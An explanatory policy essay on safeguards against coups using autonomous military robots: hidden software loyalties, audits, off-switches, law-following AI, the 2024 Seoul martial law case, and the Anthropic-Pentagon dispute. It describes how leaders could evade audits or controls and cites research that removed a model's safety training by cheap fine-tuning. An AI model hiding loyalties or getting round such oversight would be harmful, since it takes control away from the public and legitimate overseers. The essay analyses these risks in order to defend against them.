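Buying from several independent suppliers limits how much of a fleet one hidden loyalty or software flaw can affect, though this prevents a takeover only if the remaining robots or people resist. Ukraine has some of this protection by accident, because it uses many different models of ground robot. The variety makes the robots harder to maintain, but it would also make it harder to capture them all. A leader could remove this protection by standardising on the best model, and would have a good military case for doing so.

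Outside audits are meant to find hidden loyalties. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally also the training code and its change history. Developers would take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store copies in several safe places. A matching fingerprint shows that a robot is running the software the auditors examined, but the auditors could still have missed a hidden loyalty.

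Frequent wartime updates make auditing harder. If an audit takes eight weeks and a new version comes out every four, the fleet always runs software that nobody has finished checking. Engineers could reduce the problem by separating the code that decides whose orders to accept, which should seldom change, from the code that recognises tanks. A head of state who wanted to escape audits could refuse the auditors security clearances, classify their findings or cut their budget, all without tampering with the robots.

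Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch built from simple, fixed code, so that it works even if the robot's AI is disloyal. This would help against secret loyalties and some kinds of hacking. But whoever holds the switch can disarm the country, and a plotter who obtains it can immobilise the loyal robots before using his own. Giving the switches for different parts of the fleet to different people reduces that danger but makes an emergency shutdown slower.

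### Human units at home

More speculatively, Forethought considers a rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens. The robots could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other machines, but only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising.

Keeping enough human units would work against all the routes to capture, since soldiers can resist both hacked robots and robots under someone's command. These soldiers would need jammers, interceptors and other weapons that work against machines, and would have to be close enough to the capital to intervene. They could also guard the charging stations and ammunition stores, without which most ground robots stop within days.

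This safeguard is probably the hardest to defeat quickly, but a government can let it disappear over many years without anyone intending a coup. Soldiers are expensive and recruits may be scarce, so the government can replace a few more battalions with machines in each budget. A leader who wanted to act faster could send the human units to a distant border. The soldiers could also stage a coup themselves, as the presidential guards did in Niger and Gabon.

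### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If robots refused unlawful orders, a ruler who replaced soldiers with them would still face the restraint that soldiers provide. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The agents would obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, no matter who ordered them to break those laws. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever it served their master.

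Governments normally deter illegal orders by punishing those who give or carry them out. This works badly when the person giving the order may soon control the courts and the machine carrying it out can't be deterred by punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on companies, without necessarily giving them rights. Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which is nearly impossible for vague terms such as "reasonable force". Language models can already read and apply laws written in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues think developers could train them to follow a large body of existing law.

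Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The document describes how the company wants the models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Because AI could let a ruler do without other people's cooperation, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally required. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, can still be held to account by courts, elections or a free press, and is acting openly.

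*Law-Following AI* is about agents that do computer work, and Claude's constitution covers a general-purpose model. Neither was written for weapons. The software that steers an attack drone recognises shapes but cannot reason about political institutions such as a parliament. A more practical design would place a language model between the commander and the fleet to check each major order before passing it on. This would hinder a leader who tries to use his formal authority illegally, but not a hacker who sends commands straight to the robots.

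Whoever controls the model can also retrain it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A leader would need at least one engineer willing to do something similar, and enough access to install the result. Fingerprints and split access would make this harder to do unnoticed.

### Deciding what is lawful

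A military robot told to follow the law needs a rule for whose interpretation to accept, and Forethought found a danger in each option it considered. In the United States, an executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone who works in the executive branch. If military robots followed the same rule, they would treat any order as lawful once the president's lawyers approved it. The requirement to follow the law would then restrain every officer except the president.

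Making the robots obey judges instead could paralyse a legitimate government. In April 1861, with Washington almost cut off at the start of the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln allowed the army to detain suspects along the railway to the capital without bringing them before a judge. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could permit this. Lincoln ignored him, and Congress approved the policy two years later. Robots built to obey Taney's ruling would have refused an elected president's orders during a rebellion, though lawyers still debate whether Taney was right.

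The danger is smaller if the machines can refuse orders but take no other action on their own. Anthropic wants Claude to object openly, and not to deceive or sabotage the people responsible for it. Claude is absolutely barred from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, but the ban does not require it to stop others from trying. A robot built this way could refuse to arrest a president, and would also refuse to arrest lawmakers for him. Refusing can still do harm if the robots misjudge an order. For example, if an armed militia attacked the legislature, robots that refused to defend it because they mistakenly thought the order unlawful would help the militia win.

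Commanders' objections are more practical. If the model wrongly rejects one lawful order in a thousand and the force issues 5,000 orders a day, it will reject five lawful orders daily, some of them during battle. An enemy might cause more refusals by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Officers would soon demand an override, which a plotter could then use.

Horowitz's point that commanders reject unpredictable weapons applies strongly here. Unpredictability matters less if the machines check only a narrow class of orders, such as those to use force inside the country or against a legislature, court or election office. An army at war abroad would hardly ever give such an order, so mistaken refusals would do it little harm. This narrower check seems worth building, and commanders might accept it.

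### The order to clear South Korea's parliament

On the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution allows a president who declares martial law to take special measures affecting the press, public meetings, the government and the courts. The legislature is not among them, and the president must end martial law if a majority of all its members demand it. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the door and drag people out before enough lawmakers had gathered to vote. Yoon denied this.

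About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 lawmakers were inside, and all of them voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. Suppose he had sent robots, and that they had followed one of these rules:

| Rule | Go to the Assembly | Keep lawmakers out | Drag lawmakers out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the president | Obey | Obey | Obey |
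| Refuse only patently illegal orders | Obey | Unclear | Refuse |
| Never fire on citizens | Obey | Obey, by blocking the doors | Obey, if no shots are needed |
| Predict the Constitutional Court | Probably refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A ban on firing at citizens would have protected the lawmakers' lives but not their vote, since robots can block a doorway without shooting anyone. The rule on patently illegal orders fails in a similar way. The robots might already have surrounded the building and kept out enough lawmakers to prevent a majority before they received an order they would refuse.

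Having a machine predict how the court would rule gives the best result here, partly because the judges later agreed with one another. But that night the machine would have had to judge whether there was a real emergency, relying mostly on information from Yoon's government. The wording of the order would also have mattered. Yoon's defence minister testified that the order was to remove *yowon* (agents), not *uiwon* (lawmakers). A machine might have classified an order to clear a building of unidentified agents as lawful.

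The soldiers who went to the Assembly neither carried out the operation properly nor openly refused. Many moved slowly, and one colonel told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. The Constitutional Court found that lawmakers were able to vote in time because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police acted half-heartedly.

Designers could imitate this by making robots alert a legislature's members at once to any order against it, then wait, say, three hours before acting. That delay would have been enough in Seoul. It would be harmful if armed attackers really were inside the legislature, so human units would still have to handle such emergencies.

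### What American rules require

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and a second review follows before the weapons enter service. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, an official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

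The directive offers some protection against capture by outsiders. It requires cybersecurity and measures against tampering, and lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure. It offers little protection against an insider with legal authority. The reviewers approve a type of weapon rather than each order to use it, they all serve under the president, and nothing in the directive requires a weapon to recognise or refuse an illegal order. The directive is also only a departmental policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any changes to it, but this requirement does not let legislators block them.

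On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, and the latest available version is still the one from January 2023.

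Parts of the memorandum would make capture harder. It tells agencies to buy AI from multiple vendors and ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter a system the armed forces depend on. An executive who hid a loyalty or an off-switch in military software would violate it. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", so a robot that refused an illegal order would arguably be respecting the chain of command. But Trump asked for AI that is "steerable, and controllable" rather than for robots that refuse illegal orders, and he ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

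Other laws restrict the use of the armed forces at home, whether soldiers or robots. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids the army to enforce civilian law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against a rebellion and largely lets him decide when one exists.

### Germany's rules for soldiers

German law gives other institutions more power to intervene. The constitution allows the government to use the army against armed insurgents only if they threaten the state's existence or its democratic order and the police cannot cope. Either chamber of parliament can order the government to stop the operation. Soldiers must not obey an order that would make them commit a crime, and they may ignore one that violates human dignity.

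The courts have taken this independence seriously. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. A lower court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, citing freedom of conscience.

These rules protect Germans better than the American ones as long as the army consists of people. If a robot carries out an illegal order, only the people who give the order or pass it on have a duty to refuse, and an automated force has fewer such people. Parliamentary control of spending may also fail to cover cheap robots. The budget committee has long had to approve military contracts above 25 million euros, but 2,400 robots at 10,000 euros each would cost only 24 million.

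### Anthropic and the "any lawful use" clause

In the United States, the sharpest dispute over limits on military AI has been between the government and a supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used its models.

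In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on those two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose the Pentagon to sabotage or spying. Hegseth also raised the opposite possibility, that the Pentagon could treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

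Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. He formalised the designation on 3 March. In the *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company.

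Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation later that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

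The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

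On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided on the request when he wrote on 20 November, and it seems not to have done so since. As of early December 2026, Anthropic had won against one designation, but the other remained in force and let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems.

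The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos model in June, and that the memorandum allowed waivers for such cases.

### Whether a supplier should set limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. An army also needs to know that its tools will work during an operation. The risk of a coup is another reason to be cautious about giving AI executives more control, because Forethought considers them the most likely source of secret loyalties.

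That last concern applies much more to a company that can switch off or alter a military system than to one that writes conditions into a contract. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access that would let it do either once Claude was running on the government's systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and said the exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. On this view, Anthropic declined to sell its product for two purposes, as companies often do, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

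Anthropic also argued that it understood the weaknesses of its own models, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit if the law permits most of what people fear. American policy allows autonomous weapons, and the president's lawyers decide for the executive branch what else is lawful.

The two exceptions would have done little to prevent a coup, though. Anthropic could not see whether the military respected them. Its main stated objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable to control them, which would no longer apply once the models improved, although Amodei had also warned about a few people commanding a drone army. The Pentagon announced a deal with Anthropic's rival OpenAI on the day Hegseth announced the designation, and gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. A single supplier's refusal can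 therefore delay a determined government by perhaps six months.

If every leading AI company insisted on the same limits, the government could not escape them so easily, but a few executives would then be setting military policy for the whole country. Congress could avoid that by writing the limits into law. The limits would then bind every supplier and every president, and a leader who wanted to remove them would have to ask Congress for a vote.
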